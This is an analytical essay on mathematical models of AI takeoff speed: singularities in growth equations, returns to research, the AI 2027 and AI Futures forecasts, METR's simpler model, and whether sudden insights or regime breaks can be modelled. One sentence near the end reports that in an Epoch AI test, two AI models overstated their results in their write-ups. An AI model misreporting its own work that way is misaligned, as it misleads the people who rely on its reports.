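If the ratio *b* is below 1, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. That time is the length of the first doubling divided by (1 − *b*). With a first doubling of 12 months and a ratio of 0.7, the total is 40 months, about a month after the tenth doubling. The same formula gives the 36 months in Yudkowsky's example of researchers running on ever-faster chips.

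Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. Ord isn't sure that anyone working on these models believes capability would become infinite. He suggests treating singularities as physicists often do, as a sign that the model must break down before that date and something it leaves out must take over. The equation can still be useful until then. If the real limit on capability is a million times the starting level, the curve might be accurate for most of the rise.

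The singularity also exaggerates the effect of a jump. With the 10% head start and a ratio of 0.7, the equation reaches infinity after 38.1 months instead of 40. By then, AI in the forecast without the head start is at about 370 times its starting level. The gap between the two forecasts is therefore infinite, even though they reach infinity less than two months apart. Any real limit on speed or capability would keep the gap finite.

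A quantity can go to infinity without anything strange happening. Ord's example is the average time a system works before making a mistake. If the system's reliability rises to 100%, this average becomes infinite, but only because the system has stopped making mistakes on that kind of task. He thinks METR's time horizon, which rates AI by the length of the tasks it can complete, could behave similarly. An infinite time horizon wouldn't show that AI matched people at everything, let alone that its intelligence was unlimited.

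World population has already put a singularity of this kind to the test. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted the equation to 24 estimates covering nearly 2,000 years. They reasoned that people who can communicate also cooperate, so a larger population might grow at a higher percentage rate. The best fit had an exponent of about 2, which means that each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The typical error was only about 7%. Population went to infinity late in 2026, give or take five and a half years. (Their exact date, 13 November, was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday.)

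They also calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted this date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. These seemingly improving forecasts converge on a date when the predicted event didn't happen. Gibbs (2026) reports in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* that just over 8 billion people were alive that day. According to a historian Gibbs interviewed, the equation's projections were fairly accurate until about 1993. They quickly failed after that, and for mid-2023 the equation gives about 54 billion people.

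A later analysis suggests the long run of accuracy was partly luck. In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko (2025) used newer population estimates going back to 10,000 BCE and found that the curve with a singularity near 2026 fits only from about 1700 to 2000. Before that, population followed a slower curve that goes to infinity in 3130. Growth then sped up about fourfold, which Yakovenko attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. If he is right, a forecaster in 1700 with good data and the right type of equation would still have put the singularity about 1,100 years too late, because the pace changed.

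The data didn't determine the exponent either. Yakovenko describes an earlier exercise in which researchers assumed that the singularity would come in 2030, 2040 or 2050 and fitted the best curve to data up to 2000 for each date. The three curves correspond to doubling ratios of about 0.46, 0.50 and 0.54. Yakovenko considers the data too scattered to distinguish between them, although the dates span 20 years. His own formula replaces the infinity with a population peak in 2030. It fits the slowdown since 2000 well, but it always places the peak in the year of the singularity, so the fit is only weak evidence for that date.

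The 1960 equation left out people choosing to have fewer children, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs. Von Foerster and his co-authors knew this could happen. According to TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.*, von Foerster didn't really expect an infinite population. The 1960 paper ends by discussing how to prevent one, which he and his co-authors thought would require cutting the average family to slightly more than two children.

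## How do quantitative takeoff models work?

In von Foerster's equation, population growth depended directly on population. Takeoff models break the same kind of feedback loop into steps that researchers can try to measure separately. Research improves AI software, each further improvement takes more research than the last, and AI does a growing share of that research. Model-builders mostly agree on these steps but disagree about how much extra research a company gets when its AI improves, which largely determines whether progress accelerates.

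### Research in, software out

Software efficiency is how much AI capability a developer gets from a given amount of computing power. If a new training method lets a company train an equally good model on half the chips, software efficiency has doubled. Multiplying software efficiency by computing power gives effective compute, which several takeoff models use to measure AI capability.

The models borrow an equation from the economics of innovation:

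*dS/dt = R^λ S^(1−β)*

In Ord's formula, *S* is software efficiency, *R* is research labour, and λ and β are exponents. Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5. Doubling the number of researchers makes software improve only about 52% faster, and each doubling of software efficiency reduces the same team's percentage rate of improvement by 29%. A company that wants software to keep doubling every year therefore needs 78% more researchers after each doubling.

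The returns to research, *r*, are λ divided by β, which is 1.2 in this example. If research input grows steadily, *r* is how many times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input.

If AI takes over all the research and the stock of chips stays fixed, each doubling of software efficiency lets the company run twice as many AI researchers. It needs only 78% more to keep up the pace, so progress speeds up. If *r* is 0.8, the company needs 138% more researchers after each doubling but gets only 100% more, so progress slows down. If *r* is 1, the pace stays constant.

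The doubling ratio for research speed follows from *r* alone: *b = 2^(1/r − 1)*.

| Returns to research (*r*) | Extra researchers needed after each software doubling | Doubling ratio (*b*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 138% | 1.19 |
| 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 1.5 | 59% | 0.79 |
| 2 | 41% | 0.71 |
| 4 | 19% | 0.59 |

However large *r* gets, the ratio never falls below 0.5. (The earlier formula, 2^(1−p), gives the ratio for doublings of software efficiency instead. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, that ratio is 0.93, while the ratio for research speed is 0.89. The two always fall on the same side of 1.)

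Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* estimates *r* by comparing how quickly AI software has improved with how quickly the number of human researchers has grown. Software has probably improved faster, which suggests that *r* is above 1. But a headcount leaves out the extra computing power that researchers got for their experiments, which may explain some of the progress. If so, AI researchers working with a fixed stock of chips would get lower returns than this estimate suggests.

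### Davidson's models

Tom Davidson's 2023 model was an early attempt to quantify the whole feedback loop, including chip design as well as software. As the AI Futures Project describes it, Davidson begins with the computing power needed to train an AI that can do everything people can, which he estimates by comparison with the human brain. He then splits AI research into many tasks and guesses how much more effective compute it takes to automate all of them than to automate 20%. As effective compute grows, AI takes over more tasks. The added research raises software efficiency, which increases effective compute further.

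Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* gives the main result as about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them.

Davidson's model, run with his own settings, forecast human-level AI in 2040. Computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than he assumed. Updating those inputs, without changing the equations, moves the forecast about ten years earlier, to the late 2020s or early 2030s. The model continues past full automation, but Davidson doesn't claim that it handles that period well.

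Davidson and Tom Houlden model that later period in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They estimate *r* mainly from the fall over time in the computing power AI needs to reach the same performance. Better software also makes AI more capable with the same computing power, so they express those gains as an increase in the number of AI workers and raise their estimate.

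The AI Futures Project thinks that a count of workers is an unnatural unit for this and that the quality of AI's research judgement would matter more. That seems true of research, since a thousand mediocre scientists can't necessarily replace one who knows which experiment to run. But research judgement is harder to estimate, because people have barely begun to measure it, whereas they have measured efficiency trends for years.

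### Human years and speed-ups in AI 2027

AI 2027 is a scenario, published in April 2025, in which AI becomes superintelligent within a year of automating coding. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) estimates how long that transition would take, assuming that the first superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and that computing power for training stops growing.

For each step between milestones, they estimated how many years human researchers would need without help from AI. They then estimated how much AI would speed up research at the start and end of the step, and a simulation converted the human years into calendar time.

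| Step | Human years | Speed-up from AI | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 (15% chance of 0) | 5 to 25 times | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 | 25 to 250 times | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 | 250 to 2,000 times | 0.16 years |

These are medians, and the median for the whole takeoff is about a year. The 80% intervals are wide, running from 2.4 to a million human years for the last step and from June 2027 to after 2100 for the arrival of superintelligence.

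The 19 human years in the second row come from a calculation by Kokotajlo and Lifland. They suppose that it takes ten years' worth of research to reach an AI as good as the company's median researcher, and another five to match its best one, so total research grows by half between the two. They define a superintelligent researcher as one that is twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median. Total research must therefore grow by half twice more, from 15 years to about 34, which adds 19 years. If the step from median to best took ten years instead of five, the same method would give 60.

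The speed-up estimates also depend heavily on judgement. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a superhuman coder would make coding about a hundred times faster but research as a whole only five times faster, because people would still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next. For the superhuman AI researcher, they first multiplied together the separate ways it might help and got a speed-up of 417 times. They thought this was too high and relied instead on two other methods, which gave 26 and 24.

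The first of those methods starts from a hypothetical company where everyone works 30 times faster with the same chips, so each person has a thirtieth as much computing power per hour of work. In an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that they would work at 60% of their usual speed with a tenth of the computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for leading AI companies and extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth, which makes research about seven times faster overall. They then tripled the result because there would also be 30 times as many workers, multiplied it by 2.5 because every worker would match the company's best, and roughly halved it because copies of one AI share the same blind spots.

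The second method starts from a survey of five current or former employees of leading AI companies, but it uses the same factor of 2.5. That factor comes largely from a survey of eight of the forecasters' friends in the industry. Because both methods use it, the agreement between their results, 26 and 24, is weaker evidence than it looks.

The doubling ratio in this forecast is about 0.7. The AI Futures Project later found that *r* had been 2.77 in one part of the calculation and 1.56 in another, which correspond to ratios of 0.64 and 0.78. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the biggest weakness was probably that it is hard to know how to ask about human-only years. No one will ever run an experiment in which a company builds a superhuman coder and then doesn't use it for four years.

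### A curve that largely fixes the date

A companion piece, AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, estimated when the superhuman coder would arrive. A computational physicist who writes as titotal responded at length in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (June 2025). It mainly criticizes the curve that the forecasters used to extend METR's time horizon.

The time horizon here is the length of the tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long they would take a person. The forecasters started it at 15 minutes, with a first doubling time of 4.5 months. They gave about 40% probability to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Whenever doubling times shrink by a fixed percentage, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, which here is 4.5 months divided by 0.1, or 45 months.

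That calculation uses neither the starting horizon nor the horizon that a superhuman coder needs, so an AI that could at first do only tasks lasting a nanosecond would still reach an infinite horizon after 45 months.

On the accelerating curve, some large disagreements about what a superhuman coder must be able to do have little effect on when forecasters expect one. Lifland thought it would need a time horizon of ten years, while another forecaster thought a month and a half would be enough, which is 80 times shorter. If every doubling took 4.5 months, their arrival dates would be about 28 months apart. On the accelerating curve, they are only about 8 months apart. Both figures use a month of 167 working hours and exclude any speed-up from AI doing research.

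The date depends heavily on the length of the first doubling and on how much each doubling shrinks. The forecasters' 80% interval for the first doubling was 2.5 to 9 months, which puts the infinite horizon 25 to 90 months away. In the original version, they gave no range for the 10% reduction, although halving it to 5% would have doubled the time until the horizon became infinite.

Past data don't settle which curve to use. titotal fitted this one and another accelerating curve, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's results and saw almost no difference in how well they fitted. Yet one predicts an infinite time horizon by 2030, and the other a horizon of a few months. METR had only 11 data points at the time, so it isn't surprising that very different curves fit them.

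The forecasters' presentation of the model also had problems. They described a curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but in the simulation they used dates they had chosen by judgement. They also circulated a graph of time horizons that didn't come from the model.

Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. They accepted several mistakes, promised to clarify the write-up and paid titotal a $500 bounty. They agreed that their choice of accelerating curve was fairly arbitrary, though Lifland found titotal's alternative less plausible. Lifland still thought acceleration was likely at long horizons, because going from hundred-year tasks to thousand-year tasks seems much easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. He said that even without built-in acceleration, the rest of the model would put the chance of superhuman coders arriving by the end of 2027 above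 10%.

The reply reasonably defends treating 2027 as a serious possibility, and the scenario required little more than that. But the curve still isn't evidence for any particular date. The argument about thousand-year tasks gives some reason to expect doublings to get easier eventually, but it doesn't show that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, or that this speedup starts with 15-minute tasks.

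### The three stages of the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project replaced both AI 2027 models with the AI Futures Model in December 2025. One of the errors it corrected was that the old timelines model had in effect left β out of the shared equation. The forecasters had therefore assumed, without realising it, that if AI doubled the speed of research, software would improve twice as fast forever. Correcting this, along with an overestimate of how much AI helps before it can do all the coding, delayed the predicted arrival of the superhuman coder by about two years.

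The first stage of the new model runs until the arrival of the Automated Coder, which the group defines as an AI that could match the output of a company's human coders working without AI, while using no more than 5% of the company's computing power. The forecasters extend the trend in METR's time horizon to the level they guess an Automated Coder would need. They also allow for slower growth in chips and staff, for AI speeding up its own development, and for each successive doubling of the horizon getting easier.

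The last of these is the assumption titotal criticized, and it still has a large effect on the forecast. When Kokotajlo makes every doubling of the time horizon equally hard and keeps his other settings, the Automated Coder arrives five years later, in 2034.

The second stage runs from the Automated Coder to the Superhuman AI Researcher. Coding labour is now fast and plentiful, but the company still has a limited supply of chips for experiments and has to choose which experiments to run. In AXRP's interview, Lifland recalls that even unlimited coding labour would speed up research by a factor of only about 15 in the model. Better research taste keeps helping for longer, because the company learns more from each experiment. If an AI's taste is five times better, the company learns five times as much from the same chips. This stage goes faster if AI already has good taste when it automates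 coding, or if its taste improves quickly afterwards.

In the third stage, AI does all the research and keeps improving until it approaches the limits of intelligence. The group tracks several milestones on the way, including a superintelligent AI researcher and an AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. Superintelligence is an AI that is twice as far above the best humans as the best humans are above the median professional, at virtually every cognitive task. In some runs, AI reaches superintelligence within months of the Superhuman AI Researcher. In others, progress slows and AI needs more chips to improve further.

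### Why taste alone slows down in the median case

In the model, whether a takeoff accelerates depends mainly on β and a new number, *M*, which measures how much better AI's research taste gets as software improves.

With the group's median settings (*M* = 0.248 and β = 0.315), a tenfold gain in software efficiency makes AI's research about 1.77 times as productive. But each tenfold gain requires total past research to grow by a factor of about 2.07, so productivity doesn't grow fast enough to keep up. Dividing *M* by β gives an *r* of 0.79, which corresponds to a doubling ratio of 1.2, so each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the last.

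The group calls the opposite case, in which *M* is larger than β, a taste-only singularity. It occurs in 38% of the simulations. In the median case, *M* would need to be only 27% higher to equal β.

It's hard to be confident that *M* isn't 27% higher. Lifland explains in the AXRP interview that the group estimates it in two parts. One is the gap in research taste between the median and the best researcher at a leading company, which is based mostly on surveys. The other is how quickly AI's taste will move through that human range, which the group infers from how quickly AI has moved through the human range in other skills. Research taste might improve more slowly than those skills, because it takes a long time to find out whether a research decision was good. But it might improve faster if AI learns from far more experiments than any person could run.

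The estimate of β has a somewhat firmer basis, because the group starts its simulation in the 2010s and chooses a value that fits AI progress since then. But ideas may not keep getting harder to find at the same rate once AI is choosing them.

The difference from AI 2027, where the ratio was about 0.7, comes mostly from the estimate of how quickly AI's taste improves, which was only implicit in the older forecast. The median case therefore changed from a takeoff that accelerates to one that doesn't mainly because one uncertain estimate changed.

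The ratio of 1.2 also excludes growth in computing power and further gains in coding. The full model includes both, so its takeoffs are faster than one would expect from the ratio alone. This helps explain why 43% of runs go from the Automated Coder to superintelligence in under three years, although taste alone produces acceleration in only 38%.

### What the percentages count

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and the forecasters give each one a range of values with probabilities attached. The computer draws one value from each range, runs the model, and repeats this many times, a method known as Monte Carlo simulation. Some of the draws are correlated. For example, in runs where AI's coding improves quickly, its research taste tends to improve quickly too.

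The output is a set of simulated takeoffs. Lifland's 26% chance of getting from the Automated Coder to superintelligence in under a year is the share of simulations that were that fast. It reflects his uncertainty about the inputs, so someone with different guesses would get a different percentage from the same equations.

Lifland adjusted that figure only slightly, to 30%, but he raised the chance of a takeoff in under three years from 43% to 60%. He made the larger change mainly because automating chip production and much of the wider economy could bring superintelligence within three years even when research taste alone doesn't accelerate progress. He also thought companies with abundant AI labour might move to kinds of research that need fewer experiments. Both arguments seem plausible, but 17 of the 60 percentage points come from them rather than from the simulations.

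Drawing parameters at random also can't reveal that the equations are wrong. If experiments are limited by how long they take rather than by the number of chips available, every simulation will be wrong in the same way. Kokotajlo lists this possibility among the things he wants to think about more. In the AI Futures Project's December post, he says that disputes over how to model takeoff matter more at this stage than evidence about individual parameters. The spread of the simulated takeoffs therefore probably understates the uncertainty.

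### METR's eight parameters

Thomas Kwa thought that so many parameters made the model hard to understand and more likely to overfit, or match past data by accident. He was especially worried about the parameter that determines whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. Changing it could move the predicted date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, and he doubted that anyone had defined time horizons well enough to estimate it. His alternative, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, has eight parameters and doesn't use time horizons.

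Kwa keeps the shared equation but separates labour from computing power:

*dS/dt = (L/(1−f))^α C^ζ S^(1−β)*

*L* is the number of human researchers, *C* is computing power, and *f* is the fraction of research tasks that AI can do. The exponents α and ζ determine how much labour and computing power help. Kwa assumes that AI does its share so quickly that only the human share takes time. If AI can do half the tasks, people work only on the other half and finish twice as fast. At 90% the work goes 10 times as fast, and at 99% it goes 100 times as fast.

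Kwa's ranges imply that α is between about 0.1 and 0.35, so the hundredfold speed-up in labour from 99% automation would multiply research output by only about 1.6 to 5. In this model, growth in computing power adds more to research output than automation does.

The fraction *f* follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. Kwa assumes that AI could do between a quarter and a half of the tasks in January 2026, and that raising *f* from 50% to 73% takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. By his figures, effective compute was growing about 13-fold a year, 5-fold from software and 2.6-fold from hardware. If that rate continued, *f* would take between 2.7 and 7.5 years to rise from 50% to 99%. These assumptions determine much of the forecast. The simulations add the effects of automation, of ideas getting harder to find, and of slower growth in staff and chips after 2029.

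The median date for more than 99% automation is late 2032, though another passage in the same note puts it in the middle of that year. By 2035, research output is typically 300 to 3,000 times its starting level. Changing β or the speed of automation moves the date most, while the other parameters have modest effects.

Kwa made several assumptions that he expected to delay automation. In his model, AI never quite automates all of the research, its research taste doesn't improve separately from its other abilities, and software efficiency can't grow faster than exponentially unless labour or computing power does. The last two assumptions mean that the model can't produce a taste-only singularity, so its smooth curves aren't evidence against one.

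The model shows that a forecast of nearly complete automation in the early 2030s doesn't require an accelerating time horizon or 33 parameters. Kwa goes further and thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress hits a wall or people deliberately slow it down. That seems too strong, because he took his inputs from other forecasting models and from asking around, and built the whole model in about 15 hours. If the other modellers have overestimated how easily AI's gains turn into automated research, his model probably has the same error. According to METR's note, testing the model on data from before 2026 is probably not feasible, because AI did so little of the research before 2025.

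## Can a growth model allow for sudden insights?

The models described so far don't represent individual insights. They assume that software efficiency rises smoothly with research effort, whereas in reality it rises when somebody has an idea that works. This omission may not matter, since equations for gas pressure work very well without tracking individual molecules. A modeller can average insights into a trend, add random shocks, or let growth switch from one rate to another. But each method relies on future jumps resembling earlier ones, and in a takeoff they may not.

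### Averaging many small insights

Hanson's reply to Yudkowsky in 2008 was that most innovation comes in many small pieces. A carmaker improves through thousands of adjustments to tools, parts and schedules, and even a famous invention usually needs years of minor improvements before it is worth much. Hanson therefore doubted that one insight would carry one AI project far ahead of the rest. He has since pointed to academic citations, where the gap between the few heavily cited papers and all the others looks much the same from field to field. If big breakthroughs dominated AI research unusually strongly, one might expect AI to look different. (Citations are a poor measure of how much a paper improved anything, but this is at least a measurement.)

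Averaging over insights works if large ones are rare enough. Suppose researchers have a thousand insights a year, and the proportion worth more than *x* is *x^(−a)*, with the smallest worth 1. If *a* is 3, insights worth more than 2*x* are eight times as rare as those worth more than *x*, and the best one of the year typically supplies less than 1% of the total value. If *a* is 0.5, they are only 1.4 times as rare, and the year's total is on average only about twice the value of its best insight. Averaging over ten thousand insights wouldn't help in this second case, because the value of the best one grows roughly in proportion to the total.

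In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky accepted that if improvements trigger further improvements with great regularity, one could ignore the details and ask what the AI's average multiplication factor is. He disagreed with Hanson about insights into thinking itself. He argued that calculus did not change Newton's brain, but an AI that understood its own thinking better could use that knowledge to get better at finding insights, including more insights into thinking.

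In the growth equation, an ordinary insight raises only software efficiency, *S*, while an insight into thinking might also change λ or β, and so speed up all later research. Evidence about the size of ordinary insights bears on Hanson's claim, but it can't settle whether insights into thinking have the effects Yudkowsky expects.

### How large the steps have been

The research group AI Impacts looked for jumps in 37 historical technology trends, such as ship size, building height and explosive power. It extended each trend from its past and calculated how many years of progress at the old pace a new invention delivered at once, a method Katja Grace summarised in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020). Ten events clearly delivered more than a century of progress. The first nuclear weapons made the largest jump, about 7,000 years of progress in energy released per kilogram of explosive.

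So large jumps happen, but they are uncommon, and less common than ten events in 37 trends might suggest, because AI Impacts mostly chose trends that people already suspected of containing a jump. Whether a trend shows a jump also depends on the measure. Nuclear weapons, for example, brought no clear jump in explosive power per dollar. A century's worth of progress is also an odd threshold for AI. By the estimate Kwa used, AI software becomes about five times as efficient every year, so an insight worth one year's progress would be a very big event in a takeoff but fall far short of that threshold.

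In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) examined an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made AI training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed important innovations from small models to measure how much each one had contributed, and could explain less than a tenfold gain. Other innovations, which they assessed from published work, added less than another factor of ten, so most of the estimated gain remained unexplained.

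They traced much of the missing gain to innovations that help more at larger scale. The main one was the move from LSTMs, an older design that reads text one word at a time, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A transformer's advantage over an LSTM is modest in a small model and grows with the computing power used in training. Extrapolated to the largest models of 2023, their results account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from this change.

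This supports both sides of the old argument. The transformer mattered far more than any other idea, as Yudkowsky would expect. But researchers published it in 2017 and its benefits arrived over several years, as companies built larger computers, so the efficiency trend could stay fairly smooth. A forecaster who extended that trend would have forecast well without knowing that most of the gains came from a single insight.

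The same forecaster could go wrong in a software intelligence explosion, where the stock of chips is fixed and old ideas stop gaining value from growing scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a hypothetical technique that improves efficiency by 1.1 times in a small training run and 4 times in one with 100,000 times as much computing power. He agrees that such techniques weaken the case for an explosion but thinks the effect is small. AI companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and computing power doesn't grow enough in that time to inflate the figures much. Davidson is guessing how often the companies measure progress, and he asks them to publish the data that would check this.

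Progress at a fixed scale can also come in small steps. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible on standard hardware. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 improvements since May 2024 have made training 33 times as fast, an average of about 4.4% per improvement. That fits Hanson's picture well, although an average can hide a few large steps. A contest with a fixed task and a public leaderboard also encourages people to submit small gains.

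### Adding random shocks

If some jumps are too large to average away, a model can include chance. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) does this for gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, since 10,000 BCE. The non-random part of the model resembles Ord's equation with an exponent above 1, so a larger economy grows at a higher percentage rate. A random term also pushes output slightly up or down at every moment. Growth then continues from the new level, so a run of good luck makes later acceleration come sooner.

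Running the model many times gives a distribution of futures. Half the paths reach infinite output by 2047, which Roodman doesn't take literally. In the accompanying technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), he notes that the infinities disappear once the model includes natural resources, and that an explosion can then turn into a collapse. A 2026 version of the paper contrasts the long historical record with the usual expectation that growth this century will settle at 2.5% a year or less. He offers the model as an outside view, a check based on how often growth has changed before.

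Most of the historical observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the 2020 model's predictions. If the model had the right amount of randomness, only about a fifth of them would fall in that band. The predicted ranges are therefore too wide for most of history, possibly because the model uses one random term for both quiet centuries and revolutionary ones.

The random term in Roodman's model can produce a long run of luck but not a sudden jump, because the model is a diffusion, a process in which output can move far but has to pass through every value in between. Each random shock is also independent of the one before. The industrial revolution was more like two centuries of shocks in the same direction, which would be an unlikely coincidence if shocks were independent.

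A modeller can add sudden breakthroughs to a growth model explicitly. Suppose breakthroughs arrive at random, once every three years on average, and each one triples software efficiency. Over the next two years there is a 51% chance of no breakthrough, a 34% chance of one, and a 14% chance of two or more. Two or more would make software at least nine times as efficient as the underlying trend implies. This is a valid quantitative forecast even though nobody knows when the next breakthrough will come.

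The rate of such breakthroughs is hard to estimate. If a forecaster has seen three in nine years, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about one every fifteen years to about one a year. The largest jumps are the rarest, so their rate is the hardest to estimate, and they affect the forecast most. The forecaster must also assume that breakthroughs will come at the same rate once AI is doing the research, which is doubtful.

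### Changes of regime

Hanson's own model represents the largest jumps in history as changes in the growth rate. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he fitted two million years of estimated world output with a few periods of steady exponential growth, each much faster than the last.

| Mode | Time for output to double | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | |
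| Farming | 909 years | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times |

(The world economy has never grown fast enough to double every 6.3 years. In Hanson's fit it is still a mixture of farming and industry, and is approaching that rate.)

If growth sped up by another factor of 144 to 246, the economy would double every 9 to 16 days. Each growth mode also multiplied world output by a few hundred before the next one replaced it. Hanson thought this weakly suggested that a new mode might appear within a century.

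Hanson's model can represent a sudden change far larger than any ordinary fluctuation, and it gives a rough estimate of the new growth rate, though that estimate comes from only two transitions. The model doesn't explain why transitions happen, so it can't be used to predict that one is about to start, and it gives little information about the months between the old growth rate and the new one, which matter most in a hard takeoff. Roodman and Hanson described much the same history in incompatible ways. Roodman models growth as accelerating continuously with some random variation, while Hanson models it as steady for thousands of years before it shifts.

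A model can do better if it includes the cause of a transition. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, explains why growth accelerated for most of the last 10,000 years and then held steady in the richest countries for the last 150. For most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. After the demographic transition, when richer families began to have fewer children, extra output no longer produced extra people, and growth stopped accelerating. If AI can do people's work, extra output can buy extra workers again. The model doesn't predict when that will happen, but people can watch for AI that is able to do their work.

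AI has already had smaller changes of regime. Epoch AI, a research group, fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI capability and found an acceleration in three of them. The acceleration began when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, and relied more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. The fourth measure, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, followed a single straight line.

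The pseudonymous LessWrong writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, points out that the overall acceleration in 2024 came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models didn't accelerate until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. If AI coding assistance was the main cause of Anthropic's acceleration, as many people now assume, it would be part of a feedback loop that could keep speeding up progress. nostalgebraist asks whether the cause was instead reasoning training, which would have given Anthropic the same one-off gain that OpenAI got a year earlier. Both explanations fit the observed acceleration but imply different futures, so a forecaster can't choose between them by fitting the curve more carefully.

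### A break in pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI published a record of its models' progress since 2022, measured by pretraining loss. Pretraining loss is how badly a model predicts the next piece of an unfamiliar text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. OpenAI reports it as log-perplexity on its own computer code.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, for METR) calculates from these figures that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. Going from GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 to 0.76 would have taken six and a half years at the earlier rate, but takes eleven months at the new one.

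OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributes the change mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only in smaller part to automation. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on METR's analysis, gw (2026) suggests more specifically that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research to computing power it already had. If so, the insights came at an ordinary pace but took effect together. A model based on research effort might then have predicted roughly how far the loss would eventually fall, but not when.

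gw treats this as the default explanation. The published figures cover only 13 models, which is too few to confirm it.

 

The break may also be smaller than the graph suggests. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Ord worries the shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI tested the models on a fairly small amount of text.

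Loss also misses some jumps. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss doesn't register reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had almost the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) lists GPT-4o at 127 and o3 at 149 on a general capability index. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either but scored only 137. A forecaster relying on loss would have missed the arrival of reasoning models, though the index alone might not have shown that pretraining had stalled.

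### A break in mathematics

A smooth fall in loss can still produce a sudden change in what AI can do. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki recalls that the company had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year before groundbreaking results began, with a model whose log-perplexity was about 0.76. Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss, and Pachocki agrees that this wasn't clear in advance.

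In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a LessWrong post of December 2026, djbinder ranked open mathematics problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved within six months. The earlier record was four in a year, and the total from 1992 to 2025 was below 32, so the rate rose at least seventyfold. If solutions had kept arriving independently at the record rate, the chance of 32 in six months would be less than one in 10^26, so no sensible adjustment to the old rate would have allowed for the increase.

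The solutions weren't independent. Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* that a single model tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each, and produced 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released together. Some of the jump also came from people starting to give models these problems. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that when OpenAI announced ten earlier results in August, people found that other models could reproduce at least one of them. The date of a break like this therefore depends partly on when somebody tries the problems.

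The new rate can't last on this measure either, because at 32 problems every six months, the remaining 68 would run out in about a year. The jump also didn't happen in every field at once. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) found a sharp acceleration in the discovery of software vulnerabilities, some acceleration in mathematics, and nothing dramatic in optimisation, which means making programs and algorithms more efficient. Optimisation is probably the closest of the three to AI research.

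### Can AI supply the insights?

Pachocki thinks pretraining research could follow the same path as mathematics, with an "avalanche" of fundamental advances conceivable as soon as 2027. He concedes that pretraining research relies more on experiments than mathematics does, but points out that researchers have often missed simple insights for years.

Epoch AI tested something close to this in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked AI models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen, and gave them thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. Their scores are weaker evidence of invention because they already knew of the human method.

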